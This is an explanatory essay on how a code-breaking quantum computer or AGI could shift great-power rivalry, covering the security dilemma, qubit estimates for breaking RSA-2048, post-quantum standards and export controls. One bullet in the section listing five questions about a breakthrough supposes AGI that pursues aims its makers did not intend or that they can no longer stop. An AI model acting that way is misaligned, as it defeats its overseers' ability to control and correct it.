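# How breakthroughs such as practical quantum computing or artificial general intelligence affect great-power rivalry and global governance

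## What makes a technology a breakthrough for the balance of power?

The balance of power is the distribution of military and economic strength among states. It shifts when one state grows or arms faster than its rivals, often because of new technology. In 1790 Europe, India and China each had between a quarter and a third of the world's manufacturing. By 1900, after a century of industrialisation, Europe had 62 percent and China had 6 percent, and European governments were using their new wealth to rule most of the globe.

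Governments and scholars have asked whether a quantum computer that can break today's encryption, or artificial general intelligence, could cause another shift of that size, perhaps within years instead of generations.

Quantum computers calculate with the quantum states of particles or circuits, and they can in principle solve a few kinds of mathematical problem far faster than ordinary computers. Public-key encryption, which lets two computers that have never shared a secret set up a private connection, relies on some of these problems being hard to solve. Specialists call a code-breaking quantum computer, one large and reliable enough to solve them, "cryptographically relevant".

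Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most economically and militarily useful cognitive work. Definitions vary. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, each paper uses its own definition, but most include performance at or above the human level, breadth across many tasks, and some ability to act without supervision. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people at nearly all cognitive tasks.

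### The security dilemma

No world government enforces promises between states, so each must protect itself, and much of what protects one state threatens another. This is the security dilemma, which the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) analysed in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*. Britain before the First World War needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same ships could raid a rival's coast, stop its trade and cut off its colonies. When Germany began building a powerful fleet, the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, told the king that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, whereas "no naval victory could bring us any nearer to Berlin". Jervis calls the British position half correct. The German navy was indeed directed against Britain, but Germans knew that in any quarrel the Royal Navy could stop their trade and cut off their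 colonies.

The two countries were by then in an arms race, in which each side sets the pace of its build-up by the other's. Not every security dilemma produces an arms race. Jervis argues that the severity of a security dilemma depends on two things.

One factor is whether attack or defence has the advantage. Jervis asks how much a state must spend on defence to offset each dollar that a rival spends on forces for attack. Suppose, for illustration, that fifty cents of defence offsets a dollar of offence. If one state spends an extra $100 million, its rival restores its own safety with $50 million, the first state responds with $25 million, and the exchange dies out after about $200 million in total. If offsetting a dollar takes $1.50, the responses rise to $150 million, then $225 million, and keep growing. It also matters whether striking first gives an advantage. If it does, a crisis is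 dangerous even between states that would both prefer peace, because each fears that the other will attack first.

The other variable is whether weapons for defence look different from weapons for attack. If they do, a state can buy defensive weapons and its neighbours can see that it has.

Nuclear weapons complicate the scheme because no state can reliably defend its cities against them. Second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after suffering a nuclear attack, has taken the place of defence. The usual example is missile submarines hidden at sea. When both sides have this capability, neither gains by striking first. Trinkunas and Lin (2026), in their *Introduction* to a journal issue on emerging technologies, call this strategic stability, a condition in which rivals deter each other and have no rational reason to escalate to nuclear use during a conflict.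 Jervis recounts that some American analysts followed this logic around 1960 and argued that both countries would be safer if the Soviet Union hardened its missiles against American attack.

First-mover advantage is whatever a state gains by reaching a technology before its rivals. The United States had this kind of lead as the only nuclear power from 1945 until the first Soviet test in 1949. Decisive strategic advantage is a much larger lead, big enough for a state to get its way against all rivals and to keep that position. The American monopoly fell well short of this. A state would have decisive strategic advantage if it could destroy every rival's nuclear forces without suffering retaliation and then stop anyone from rebuilding them.

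Dual-use technology has both civilian and military uses. The same kind of image-recognition software can tag holiday photographs and pick out objects in military drone video.

### From invention to power

The Royal Navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918 but made little use of it. Its admirals had the best battleships in the world and saw the carrier mainly as a way to launch aircraft that could spot targets for the battleships' guns. The American and Japanese navies, which had less invested in the battleship, changed naval warfare by using the carrier as a floating airfield that could strike on its own.

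In *The Diffusion of Military Power*, the political scientist Michael Horowitz (2010) draws on cases of this kind to argue that a state can benefit from a military innovation only if it has the money to buy or build it and a military that can change its recruiting, training and operations to suit. Who gains depends on which of these is scarcer. Expensive innovations favour rich states, but innovations that disrupt how a military is organised can hurt them, because a large and successful military has the most habits to unlearn and the most senior officers whose standing depends on the old way of fighting.

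Carriers demand a great deal of both. The Soviet Union tried for decades to master carrier warfare and failed. As of 2018, China was only starting to become competent at it after two decades of work (Horowitz, 2018, *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*). Most countries have not tried and have instead bought submarines and anti-ship missiles, which threaten carriers at far lower cost.

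Nuclear weapons are very expensive but require little reorganisation, and even a crude bomb confers great power, so for a long time they widened the gap between the major powers and everyone else. But Strategic Studies Quarterly's review of *The Diffusion of Military Power* notes that the cost falls as knowledge spreads, and that many states that could have built a bomb chose American protection instead. The review also describes an innovation that worked against the leading power. Britain's all-big-gun battleship, the *Dreadnought*, outclassed every older battleship, and Britain owned more of those than any other country. Germany had a smaller old fleet to rebuild or abandon, and it gained ground after a period of inferiority.

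How quickly rivals can copy a technology also matters. In the 2018 article, Horowitz contrasts stealth aircraft with railways. Stealth has only military uses and is complex and costly, so few states can imitate it. Railways let armies move and mass faster than ever before, but merchants also wanted them, and dense networks soon spread to so many countries that none could keep a lasting advantage. A state could still gain an advantage by using them better than its rivals. By the middle of the nineteenth century, every country in Europe could get railways, rifles and the telegraph. Prussia was the first to combine them for rapid attack, and others then reorganised their armies to match.

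In a 2018 article, Horowitz wrote that AI resembled electricity or the combustion engine more than any weapon, and he left open how much it would favour early leaders. If military AI stayed close to commercial AI, it would spread quickly and leaders would struggle to stay ahead. Early leaders would gain more if the useful military versions came out of secret defence research, or if only the richest could afford the necessary compute (the computing power used to train or run AI systems). The article deals with narrow AI, systems built for a single task, and treats AGI as distant and uncertain. Its view of the technology is therefore dated, but both outcomes remain possible.

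Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, also doubts that the country that invents a technology gains the most power from it, but he focuses on the civilian economy. His book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) is about general-purpose technologies, which are foundational advances, such as electricity, that nearly every industry can use. Such advances are hard for one country to monopolize. Ding argues that the country that spreads them most widely through its economy pulls ahead, because widespread use raises overall productivity, which largely determines which economy leads in the long run.

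Ding disputes the belief that power goes to whoever dominates a few fast-growing new industries. Germany led the world in chemistry in the late nineteenth century, yet the United States overtook Britain as the leading economy, helped by the spread of machine tools and interchangeable parts. Japan is a stronger test of the belief, because it led in consumer electronics and semiconductors in the 1980s and many Americans expected it to become the leading economy. In China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Jeffrey Ding*, Ding says that Japan's productivity kept pace with that of the United States in the industries that made information technology but fell far behind in those that used it heavily.

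Ding argues that a technology spreads mostly through a broad base of ordinary engineers who know how to apply it. Britain's mechanics' institutes trained such people through evening lectures in the first industrial revolution, and computer science degrees did so in the third. Ding concludes that American export controls on advanced AI chips, which aim to deny China the most advanced AI, rest on the wrong model of how countries win.

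The roundtable *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025) raises several substantial objections to the book's theory. Daniel Drezner points out that the theory works in hindsight, but nobody can reliably tell in advance which technologies will turn out to be general-purpose. The lag between invention and payoff is also so long that the outcome may be set decades before anyone notices. David Kang thinks Japan lost for a simpler reason, that it had too few people ever to match the American economy. Ding replies that Japan came close enough to be a real challenger, since in the early 1990s its output per person peaked at about 85 percent of the American level and its total output reached 71 percent. This reply addresses Kang's objection better than Drezner's.

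Horowitz and Ding are partly talking about different things, since Horowitz studies fleets and doctrines and Ding studies national productivity. A military that adopts a weapon well can upset the balance of power within a few years, while the shifts Ding describes take decades. Which argument applies depends on the technology. A code-breaking quantum computer could matter without spreading through an economy, because a single intelligence agency could use it, and such agencies already read other people's messages. In Horowitz's terms, it looks expensive but organisationally easy to adopt, more like nuclear weapons than aircraft carriers.

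AGI is harder to classify. By definition it would be general-purpose, the kind of technology Ding's theory covers. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a study from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, similarly argues that a state that built AGI would still have to turn it into wealth or military strength, and that the system would have to do valuable tasks more cheaply than the alternatives. But the bottleneck in Ding's theory is the supply of trained people. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen, also writing in the roundtable, ask whether AI could be an exception because it replaces workers and might drive its own spread. If AI could supply the engineers, the decades-long lag might shrink, and being first would matter more than it did with electricity. The historical cases cannot settle this, because no earlier technology could do the work of adopting it.

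### Acting on what a technology might do

In September 2017 the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, said of AI that "whoever becomes the leader in this sphere will become the ruler of the world". The same year, China published a national AI strategy that aimed for a first-mover advantage. Governments were already competing over AI, though Horowitz judged months later that no military had yet used it in a way that amounted to a military innovation.

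Expecting a technology has its own effects, which begin before anyone has it and can occur even if it disappoints or never arrives. A government that expects a code-breaking quantum computer has to replace its encryption before the machine exists. A government that expects a rival to be much stronger in ten years may not believe any promise the rival makes today about how it will use that strength. Theorists call this the commitment problem.

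As Jervis puts it, leaders act on the vulnerability they feel, and that feeling can be wrong. The standard example is 1914. Prussia's quick victories under Bismarck had persuaded most European statesmen that attackers had the advantage, that the next war would be short with light losses, and that whoever moved first could wreck the other side's mobilisation. Machine guns and trenches proved them wrong on every point, but by then their belief had helped to cause the war. Leaders can just as easily underestimate a threat. British leaders in the 1930s, anxious not to repeat 1914, mistook Hitler for an insecure statesman with limited grievances.

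Karl Mueller applies the point to AGI in one of the papers by Kreps and colleagues. Even if no AI system could ever help a state destroy an enemy's nuclear forces in a single strike, a rival that believed otherwise might attack to prevent it. Better information would help, but CNAS warns that AGI might not arrive as a single observable event, which would leave each government guessing how much progress the other had made.

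### Five questions to ask of a breakthrough

Much of what a new technology does to relations between great powers turns on the answers to five questions.

- How large and lasting is the lead? Cost, the reorganisation required and the speed of copying all bear on this. A lead that rivals can close in a year or two is worth less, and may also be less frightening, than one that keeps growing.
- Can rivals see it? Jervis argues that inspection eases the security dilemma when each side would cooperate if it expected the other to, because it relieves immediate fears and gives warning of later dangers. Governments that cannot see tend to assume the worst.
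- Can a defence cancel it? Submarines and anti-ship missiles gave weaker navies an answer to the carrier. If a cheap answer exists, states can protect themselves without threatening anyone.
- Can outsiders tell military use from civilian use? Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, two other contributors to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argue that with AI they often cannot, and that inspectors who tried would have to look deep into a country's military and commercial secrets.
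- Does the technology endanger its owner? Most weapons threaten mainly the other side. CNAS counts large-scale misalignment or loss of control, meaning AI that pursues aims its makers did not intend or that they can no longer stop, among the ways in which AGI could cost a state power, and that state might be the one that built it.

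## What would a quantum computer that breaks today's encryption change?

Public-key encryption uses a pair of keys. A bank, for example, publishes one key, which anyone can use to lock a message, and keeps the other, which unlocks it. The scheme is safe only as long as nobody can work out the private key from the public one.

In RSA, one of the oldest public-key systems, the private key depends on two large prime numbers and the public key contains their product. A computer can multiply two primes instantly, but no publicly known method lets an ordinary computer recover them in a reasonable time from a product of 2,048 binary digits (617 decimal digits). Keys of this size, called RSA-2048, are the usual benchmark for quantum attacks. In elliptic-curve encryption, a user instead starts from a fixed point on a curve and repeats an operation a secret number of times. Everyone can see the end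 point, but working out the number of repetitions is hard. Elliptic-curve keys are just over a tenth as long as RSA keys of similar strength.

Both methods are slow, so computers use them only to open a conversation and agree on a secret key. A faster cipher then encrypts the messages. Quantum computers have only a modest known advantage against such ciphers, and longer keys offset it. But an eavesdropper who breaks the opening exchange learns the secret key and can read everything that follows.

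Digital signatures, which prove who sent a message, also rely on the same mathematics. In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) list software updates, electronic passports and administrators' access to cloud servers among the things elliptic-curve methods protect. An attacker who could forge signatures could pass off malicious software as a genuine update.

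### Shor's algorithm

In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found a quantum algorithm that solves both problems quickly. To factor a number, it looks for a repeating pattern. For example, dividing the powers of 2 (2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and so on) by 15 leaves the remainders 2, 4, 8, 1, 2, 4, 8, 1, which repeat every four steps. A cycle of four means that 15 divides 2⁴ − 1 exactly. That number splits into (2² − 1) × (2² + 1), or 3 × 5, the prime factors of 15. With larger numbers, each bracket usually only shares a factor with the number being factored, and an ordinary computer can extract it easily. If this fails, the attacker tries again with the powers of a different number.

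For RSA-2048, the length of the cycle can be a number with hundreds of digits, far too many steps for an ordinary computer to work through. A quantum computer can hold a vast number of exponents in superposition, a combination of many states, and calculate all their remainders in a single pass. Reading out the result at that point would give only one random entry, so Shor's algorithm first makes the possible results interfere like waves. Results that carry no information about the cycle's length cancel out, while those that reveal it reinforce one another. *Building Shor's Algorithm in Lean* (2026) sets out this method of factoring an RSA-2048 key in the language of a computer proof checker. The mathematics is settled, and the remaining obstacle is building the machine.

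Qubits, the quantum counterparts of bits, lose their state when heat, vibration or stray fields disturb them even slightly. Designers of superconducting machines commonly assume one error per thousand operations. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits* (Gidney, 2025) estimates that breaking one RSA-2048 key would take about 6.5 billion of the most resource-intensive operations. Without error correction, the calculation would fail almost at once.

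Error correction spreads one reliable "logical" qubit over many physical ones. The machine repeatedly compares neighbouring qubits, which exposes errors without reading the information they hold, since reading it would destroy it. Gidney's design keeps 1,280 logical qubits in dense storage, at 430 physical qubits each, or 550,400 in all. Another 131 in active use need 1,352 each, which adds 177,112, and a workspace for the calculation takes 170,352 more. The total is 897,864 physical qubits, which Gidney rounds up to a million to leave some slack. One run lasts about 12 hours and an attack needs about nine runs, so breaking a key takes roughly five days.

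### How the estimates fell

Six years earlier, *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours* (Gidney and Ekerå, 2019) estimated that the same task would take 20 million qubits. Both estimates assume the same hardware, a flat grid of superconducting qubits that interact only with their neighbours and complete a round of error correction every microsecond. The twentyfold reduction came entirely from better algorithms and error correction, though the newer method takes longer to run. Gidney wrote in 2025 that he saw no way to cut the number by another factor of ten without changing the physical assumptions.

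On 30 March 2026 two teams published lower figures, and one of them changed the assumptions. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (Cain, Xu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fixed grid with single atoms that lasers hold and move. Because any atom can be moved next to any other, the machine can use error-correcting codes that encode far more logical qubits in the same number of physical ones, roughly one for every three physical qubits in memory.

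The design with about 10,000 atoms would take nearly three years to break one elliptic-curve key, and one with 26,000 atoms would take 10 days. RSA-2048 is harder and would take 97 days with about 102,000 atoms. The smaller designs, of 11,000 to 14,000 atoms, could also break RSA-2048 in principle, but Sharma and Lau (2026) calculate in *Shared Lookups and Lazy Residues* that one of them would need 25 to 29 years. Cain and colleagues assume that each round of error correction takes a millisecond, a thousand times longer than on a superconducting machine, and recent experiments with atoms took several milliseconds. Most of Cain's team also work for Oratomic, which develops atom-based quantum computers.

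The other March result, from a Google-led team (Babbush and colleagues), covers only elliptic curves and keeps the superconducting grid. The team estimates that fewer than 500,000 qubits could break a 256-bit key in minutes.

Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues (2026), most of them at the French company Alice & Bob, calculate in *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* that 22,593 "cat qubits" could break RSA-2048 in just over three days. Cat qubits are superconducting circuits with built-in protection against one of the two main kinds of error. The estimate assumes this protection lasts about a hundred years, far longer than anything measured so far. If it lasts only an hour, the number of qubits needed doubles to about 45,000. In November, Sharma and Lau lowered the estimated time on Gidney's type of machine to 2.7 days, still with just under a million qubits.

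| Estimate | Key | Hardware | Physical qubits | Time per key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | RSA-2048 | Superconducting grid | 20 million | 8 hours |
| Gidney, 2025 | RSA-2048 | Superconducting grid | Under 1 million | Under a week |
| Babbush and colleagues, March 2026 | 256-bit elliptic curve | Superconducting grid | Under 500,000 | Minutes |
| Cain and colleagues, March 2026 | 256-bit elliptic curve | Movable atoms | 26,000 | 10 days |
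| Cain and colleagues, March 2026 | RSA-2048 | Movable atoms | 102,000 | 97 days |
| Pappalardo and colleagues, October 2026 | RSA-2048 | Cat qubits | 22,593 | 3.1 days |
| Sharma and Lau, November 2026 | RSA-2048 | Superconducting grid | Under 1 million | 2.7 days |

### The machines of late 2026

No quantum computer that can break today's encryption exists yet. *Benchmarking the computational power of quantum computers* (Proctor, Hart and colleagues, September 2026) reports tests of four leading processors, which ran random programs of increasing size until they failed. The score is roughly the number of operations in the largest program that a machine completes reliably. Quantinuum's 98-qubit Helios scored 1,504, Google's 105-qubit Willow scored 216, and a 156-qubit IBM processor scored 204. Breaking RSA-2048 encryption needs a score of about 250 million, more than 100,000 times Helios's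 score. Many of the testers work for Quantinuum, whose machines scored highest, but the gap would be very large whichever company ranked first.

Scores for machines without error correction have doubled about every 1.4 years at Quantinuum and every 2.1 years at IBM. At that pace, they would reach the necessary range between 2050 and 2070. Effective error correction should let scores climb much faster, and some companies promise machines capable of major scientific work in the early 2030s. Proctor and colleagues calculate that scores would have to grow four times as fast as they have so far to meet those dates.

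Error correction works on a small scale. Berthusen, Lavasani and colleagues (2026) stored two logical qubits in 20 of Helios's physical ones, with about five errors per 100,000 rounds for each logical qubit (*Experimental validation of a compact fault-tolerant architecture for trapped ions*). Gidney's design needs more than 1,400 logical qubits, each with about one error per thousand trillion rounds. In late November, Hughes (2026) reported that Helios had reached a record-low failure rate of 0.0005 percent (*'A new record in quantum error correction'*). For now, though, error correction lowers performance in a full calculation. When Proctor and colleagues ran their test on a simple error-corrected version of Helios, the score fell to 40.

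Proctor and colleagues tested no atom-based machine. Cain and colleagues note that experimenters have run error-corrected operations on up to about 500 atoms and have trapped 6,100 in a single array without computing on them. *Strategic Plan for Neutral Atom Quantum Computation* (2026) describes an emerging path to between 10,000 and 100,000 atoms, with significant technical challenges. The designs in the March estimate fall within that range, so a code-breaking machine in the 2030s is plausible but far from assured.

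### Harvest now, decrypt later

An intelligence agency can record encrypted traffic today, store it, and read it once a quantum computer can break the encryption. *Vying for Quantum Supremacy* (Federici, 2025), a staff paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, states that adversaries such as China are already doing this. Outsiders can rarely confirm such a claim, because copying a message leaves no mark on it. But the practice has a precedent. American code-breakers kept enciphered Soviet telegrams from the 1940s and went on decrypting them until 1980, and the results helped expose Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had passed atomic secrets to Moscow.

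The mathematician Michele Mosca reduced the timing problem to one inequality. Let *x* be the number of years information must stay secret, *y* the number of years it takes to replace the encryption, and *z* the number of years until a quantum computer can break it. If *x* + *y* > *z*, some information will be exposed while it still needs to be secret.

Suppose that a foreign ministry's messages must stay secret for 25 years, that migrating to quantum-resistant encryption takes 9 years, and that a quantum computer able to break the old encryption is 12 years away. The last message sent under the old encryption, in year 9, must stay secret until year 34, but an adversary who recorded it could read it in year 12, which is 22 years too early. A message sent today could be read 13 years too early. Only messages that need to stay secret for three years or less would be safe throughout the migration.

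A faster migration protects future messages but not traffic that someone has already recorded. The ministry also has to decide without knowing *z*, the time until a quantum computer can break its encryption. *Before Q-Day* (Kop and Federici, 2026) estimates that a typical migration takes a decade or more, with weapons, industrial controls and satellites among the slowest systems to change. It concludes that work has to start now even if the machine arrives only in 2035.

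The deadline for replacing digital signatures is less strict than the one for encryption. Forging the signature on an old message is usually pointless, so the owner of a signature system mainly has to replace it before the quantum computer arrives. In the example, the ministry finishes in time because the replacement takes 9 years and the computer arrives in 12.

### Who would gain, and for how long?

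A quantum computer that breaks today's encryption would mainly benefit states that already intercept traffic on a large scale, because the machine is of little use to a spy agency without something to decrypt. These states would gain most against targets that were slow to change their encryption.

The speed of a code-breaking quantum computer matters as much as having one. Modern internet protocols usually create a fresh key for every session, so each recorded conversation needs its own calculation. The atom-based machine that takes 10 days per elliptic-curve key could decrypt about 36 conversations a year, while a superconducting machine that took 20 minutes could decrypt about 26,000. Only a large fleet of fast machines would come close to justifying Federici's claim that the first country to succeed could put essentially all encrypted data at risk. The owner of a slow machine would have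 to choose targets carefully and would do best with old systems in which a single key protects years of traffic.

A quantum computer that breaks today's encryption can be compared to Allied code-breaking in the Second World War. British code-breakers at Bletchley Park, building on Polish work, read many of the messages that German forces enciphered on Enigma machines, and the Royal Navy used what they learned to steer convoys away from submarines. In the Pacific, American code-breakers read enough of Japan's main naval code to anticipate the attack on Midway in June 1942.

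The Allies worked hard to hide their codebreaking. Before attacking a supply convoy in the Mediterranean, British commanders often sent a reconnaissance aircraft for the convoy's crews to see, so that the enemy would think the aircraft had found them. Britain kept the secret until the 1970s. The Allies could also lose their access suddenly, as they did in February 1942, when the German navy added a fourth rotor to the Enigma machines on its Atlantic submarines and Bletchley Park could not read that traffic for most of the year.

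The owner of a code-breaking quantum computer would have the same motive for secrecy, since announcing it would push every target to finish replacing its encryption. The owner would also face the same limits on use. Quietly reading messages might go unnoticed for years, but forging a software update would leave evidence that the victim could find.

In other respects, the comparison with Enigma fails. German commanders kept trusting Enigma, whereas every government has had public warning of Shor's algorithm since 1994 and can already switch to post-quantum cryptography, which runs on ordinary computers and is designed to resist quantum attack. Once Bletchley Park worked out a network's settings for the day, it could read all of that day's messages on the network, while a quantum computer would often have to break each session separately. Wartime decrypts were also valuable mainly because they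 were recent. The first messages a quantum computer decrypted would be old recordings, which might reveal agents, weapon designs or negotiating habits but would seldom reveal an imminent attack.

The advantage would therefore probably fade, because new traffic would become unreadable as targets changed their encryption, and the archive would lose value with age. Federici instead expects the first country to field quantum technology at scale to gain a durable advantage, because the race is to solve new problems rather than refine existing products. That argument is weaker for code-breaking than for quantum technology as a whole, because the falling estimates were published openly, for several kinds of hardware, and a rival can read the same papers.

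Open publication of quantum attacks may be ending. Babbush and colleagues argue that researchers should stop publishing the details of improved attacks. They withheld their own circuits and instead published a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical certificate that lets others confirm the circuits' size without seeing them. If more teams do the same, rivals will find it harder to detect a lead or copy the work behind it.

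Even a long lead would fall well short of a decisive strategic advantage. It could let a government learn a great deal about a rival's diplomacy, industry and military planning, but it would not by itself disarm a state with nuclear weapons.

### The United States and China

Federici judges that the United States still leads in most quantum research and that China leads in quantum communications. China has nearly matched the United States in superconducting quantum computers, and its Zuchongzhi-3 has 105 qubits, as many as Willow. China also announced a 504-qubit machine in 2024 and began commercial deliveries of a 100-atom machine in 2025. But the number of qubits is a poor guide to what a machine can do. In tests by Proctor and colleagues, IBM's 156-qubit machine did far less than Quantinuum's 98-qubit machine. They tested no Chinese machine, so no comparable score exists for the two countries.

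Federici also reports that Chinese machines rely heavily on imported cooling equipment, optics and control components, and that independent teams have not replicated most of China's reported results. Alibaba and Baidu have closed their quantum laboratories, reportedly because the government wanted central control. But state money remains plentiful. According to Kop and Federici, China's five-year plan, adopted in March 2026, lists quantum technology first among seven industries of the future, and a national fund has backed three regional quantum funds with about $17.5 billion. In the United States, IBM alone has committed more than $10 billion, and the Commerce Department has signed letters of intent worth roughly $2 billion with quantum firms.

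The Commission goes further than this evidence. It assumes that China is aggressively pursuing a code-breaking quantum computer and hiding where its best programmes are and how far they have progressed. This is a reasonable basis for planning, since a state with such a machine would hide it. But secrecy is equally consistent with a programme that is behind. Federici's paper says that Beijing usually advertises its apparent successes, and that its secrecy raises the risk of miscalculation about its progress. Chinese planners have just as much reason to suspect a hidden American programme. Federici also co-wrote *Before Q-Day*, so the two works are not independent support for the Commission's view.

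China's lead in quantum communications is mainly defensive. Quantum key distribution sends encryption keys as single particles of light, and measuring the particles disturbs them, which reveals an eavesdropper. Chinese leaders increased investment after the 2013 leaks about American surveillance, and the country's network now has more than 12,000 kilometres of fibre and reaches 80 cities. Its relay stations are weak points because they must decrypt each key and encrypt it again before passing it on, so anyone who controls a station can read the keys. The US National Security Agency advises against using quantum key distribution for national security systems and prefers post-quantum cryptography, which runs on existing equipment.

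### Quantum sensing and submarines

Qubits are hard to control because tiny disturbances affect them. Quantum sensors use the same sensitivity in atoms to measure gravity, magnetic fields and time very precisely. Federici suggests that such sensors could help militaries detect submarines, which would threaten the second-strike capability that depends on keeping missile submarines hidden.

Physics sharply limits how far away a sensor can detect a submarine. The magnetic field of a compact object such as a submarine weakens with the cube of distance, so a sensor a thousand times more sensitive detects it only ten times as far away. Well before reaching that sensitivity, the sensor also picks up interference from waves, rocks on the seabed and the aircraft that carries it. Detection by gravity is even less promising because a submerged submarine weighs the same as the water it displaces and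 barely changes the gravitational pull on a distant instrument.

Kop and Federici consider the threat that quantum sensors pose to submarines real but easy to oversell. They cite a British team that located a buried tunnel from the surface to within a metre. A submarine would be harder to find because it is farther away and moves, and a searcher would have to cover the ocean in narrow strips. Quantum sensors may even help submarines hide, since very precise gyroscopes and accelerometers would let a crew navigate for longer without coming near the surface for a satellite signal.

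## How have governments prepared for quantum code-breaking?

Governments compete to build quantum computers but mostly share the defence against them. They subsidise their own quantum industries and restrict what rivals can buy, but the new encryption is a public standard that China and Britain can both download and use freely.

### Funding and export controls

In the United States, the National Quantum Initiative Act of 2018 set up a federal research programme. The act expired in 2023 and Congress has not renewed it (House Republican Policy Committee, 2026), but the government still funds quantum research in other ways. Kop and Federici describe more than $1 billion from its semiconductor programme and a plan to have a scientifically useful quantum computer at an Energy Department site by 2028. Federici reports that China announced a state-led venture fund of about $138 billion in March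 2025, which covers quantum technology along with AI, hydrogen energy and other fields.

Governments justify most of this spending by citing benefits to science and industry. But a computer with enough reliable qubits for advanced chemistry could probably run Shor's algorithm too, so a rival learns little about how a machine will be used from its stated purpose.

In 2024 the United States, Britain, France, Canada and several other allies put matching export controls on quantum computers. They acted through national laws because the usual forum, the 42-member Wassenaar Arrangement, decides by consensus and includes Russia. The American rule starts at 34 qubits and covers larger machines even if they have higher error rates. A computer with 34 to 99 qubits needs an export licence only if its two-qubit operations fail at most once in 10,000 times. From 100 to 199 qubits the limit is once in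 1,000, and a machine with 2,000 or more needs a licence regardless of its error rate. The rule also covers specialised refrigerators, control components, software and technical know-how. The United States normally rejects applications to export to China.

These thresholds are far below what a machine would need to break encryption. An ordinary server with about 275 gigabytes of memory can simulate 34 perfect qubits. Yet Quantinuum's 98-qubit Helios, which led the 2026 benchmark tests, makes about eight errors per 10,000 two-qubit operations and so falls just outside the 2024 limits. With two more qubits of the same quality, it would be covered. Governments have aimed the controls at the next generations of machines, before anyone knows which design will succeed.

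Export controls also burden researchers. Under American law, explaining a controlled design to a foreign colleague in the same laboratory counts as an export to that colleague's country. American quantum laboratories rely heavily on foreign scientists, so the Commerce Department issued a general licence that lets most of this work continue, with extra reporting for citizens of countries such as China. Published research is exempt. The rules still create paperwork and delays, and they keep some joint projects from starting, though this effect is hard to measure. Kop and Federici favour controls, but only where they deny a rival a specific military capability, and would leave civilian science unrestricted. They also note that no country can make all the parts of a quantum computer by itself.

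Since January 2025, US Treasury rules have barred Americans from investing in Chinese firms that develop quantum computers or make their critical components. In June 2026, President Trump signed an order on quantum innovation. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, it directs agencies to protect quantum technology and align American controls with those of allies.

China has responded by trying to rely less on foreign technology. Federici traces this effort to American restrictions on the telecommunications company Huawei and on military-linked supercomputing laboratories around 2019, which made Beijing look for forms of advanced computing that foreign governments could not cut off. Local firms supplied the lasers for China's first commercial atom-based quantum computer, and a state newspaper celebrated the reduced dependence on imports. In March 2026, Beijing issued an order on supply-chain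 security that ties together its own export controls, investment screening and data rules. China's drive for self-reliance predates the 2024 controls, but they gave it another reason to continue. They may also slow China for some years because it relies on imported parts.

### How the new encryption became a standard

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American agency that sets civilian encryption standards, chose the replacements through an open competition. In 2016 it invited cryptographers worldwide to propose algorithms. Teams from dozens of countries submitted 82, of which 69 met the entry requirements. NIST published these and invited anyone to try to break them.

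The attacks broke some candidates very late in the selection process. In 2022 a researcher broke Rainbow, a finalist for digital signatures, in a weekend on a laptop. A few months later two mathematicians in Belgium broke SIKE, which was still under consideration for encryption, in about an hour on a single processor core. Both schemes had survived years of public scrutiny. A state that designed its encryption in secret might have started using either one.

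NIST issued its first three post-quantum standards in August 2024. The main one for agreeing on secret keys, ML-KEM, came from a largely European team. Its public key is in effect a long list of equations in hidden numbers, each made slightly wrong on purpose. If the equations were exact, school algebra would reveal the hidden numbers. But the errors grow with each step of the algebra until they obscure the answer. Nobody knows an efficient way to recover the numbers, on an ordinary computer or a quantum one. Cryptographers call this approach lattice cryptography.

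The other two standards are for signatures. One also uses lattices, and the other uses hash functions, which scramble data in a way that is hard to reverse. In 2025 NIST chose a second key-agreement method, based on error-correcting codes, in case lattices fail. That precaution looks sensible, because a single discovery could expose almost everyone if they all adopt one family of mathematics. Soghoian (2026) recounts in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that on 30 November 2026 the AI company Anthropic published research on lattice cryptography, which outside experts judged interesting but no threat to the encryption in use.

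Chinese cryptographers took part in NIST's competition, and one of their designs reached the second round. But China is developing its own standards, and in February 2025 a government-linked institute invited proposals from around the world. China already requires home-grown ciphers in many government and commercial systems. It also has reason to distrust NIST's standards, because documents leaked in 2013 strongly suggested that the National Security Agency (NSA), which both breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, had planted a back door in a random-number generator that NIST standardised. NIST's open competition makes another back door much harder to plant, but it cannot rule out that the NSA knows of a weakness. A national standard is not necessarily a hostile act, since South Korea, an American ally, has also run its own competition.

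### The deadlines

In June 2026, the White House issued an executive order, *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), that set binding dates for the most important civilian federal systems. According to SecureWorld's *2030 Clock Is Ticking*, the order brought the federal timetable forward by nearly five years. National security systems, including those that hold classified information, follow a separate NSA schedule. British and European Union dates are mostly guidance.

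| Government | Date | What should have changed |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 January 2027 | New purchases for national security systems |
| United States | End of 2030 | Key agreement on the most important civilian federal systems |
| United States | End of 2030 | Federal contractors' systems, under a rule still to be made |
| United States | End of 2031 | Digital signatures on the most important civilian federal systems |
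| United Kingdom | End of 2030 | Highest-priority systems |
| United Kingdom | 2035 | All systems |
| European Union | End of 2026 | Every member state has begun its transition |
| European Union | End of 2030 | High-risk uses |
| European Union | End of 2035 | As many medium-risk uses as feasible |

The American order asks agencies to help banks, utilities and hospitals plan the switch, but does not require them to make it. Some companies are moving faster than any government. Google aims to finish switching its products by 2029, and in December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI set a target of the first half of 2027.

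### The warning of December 2026

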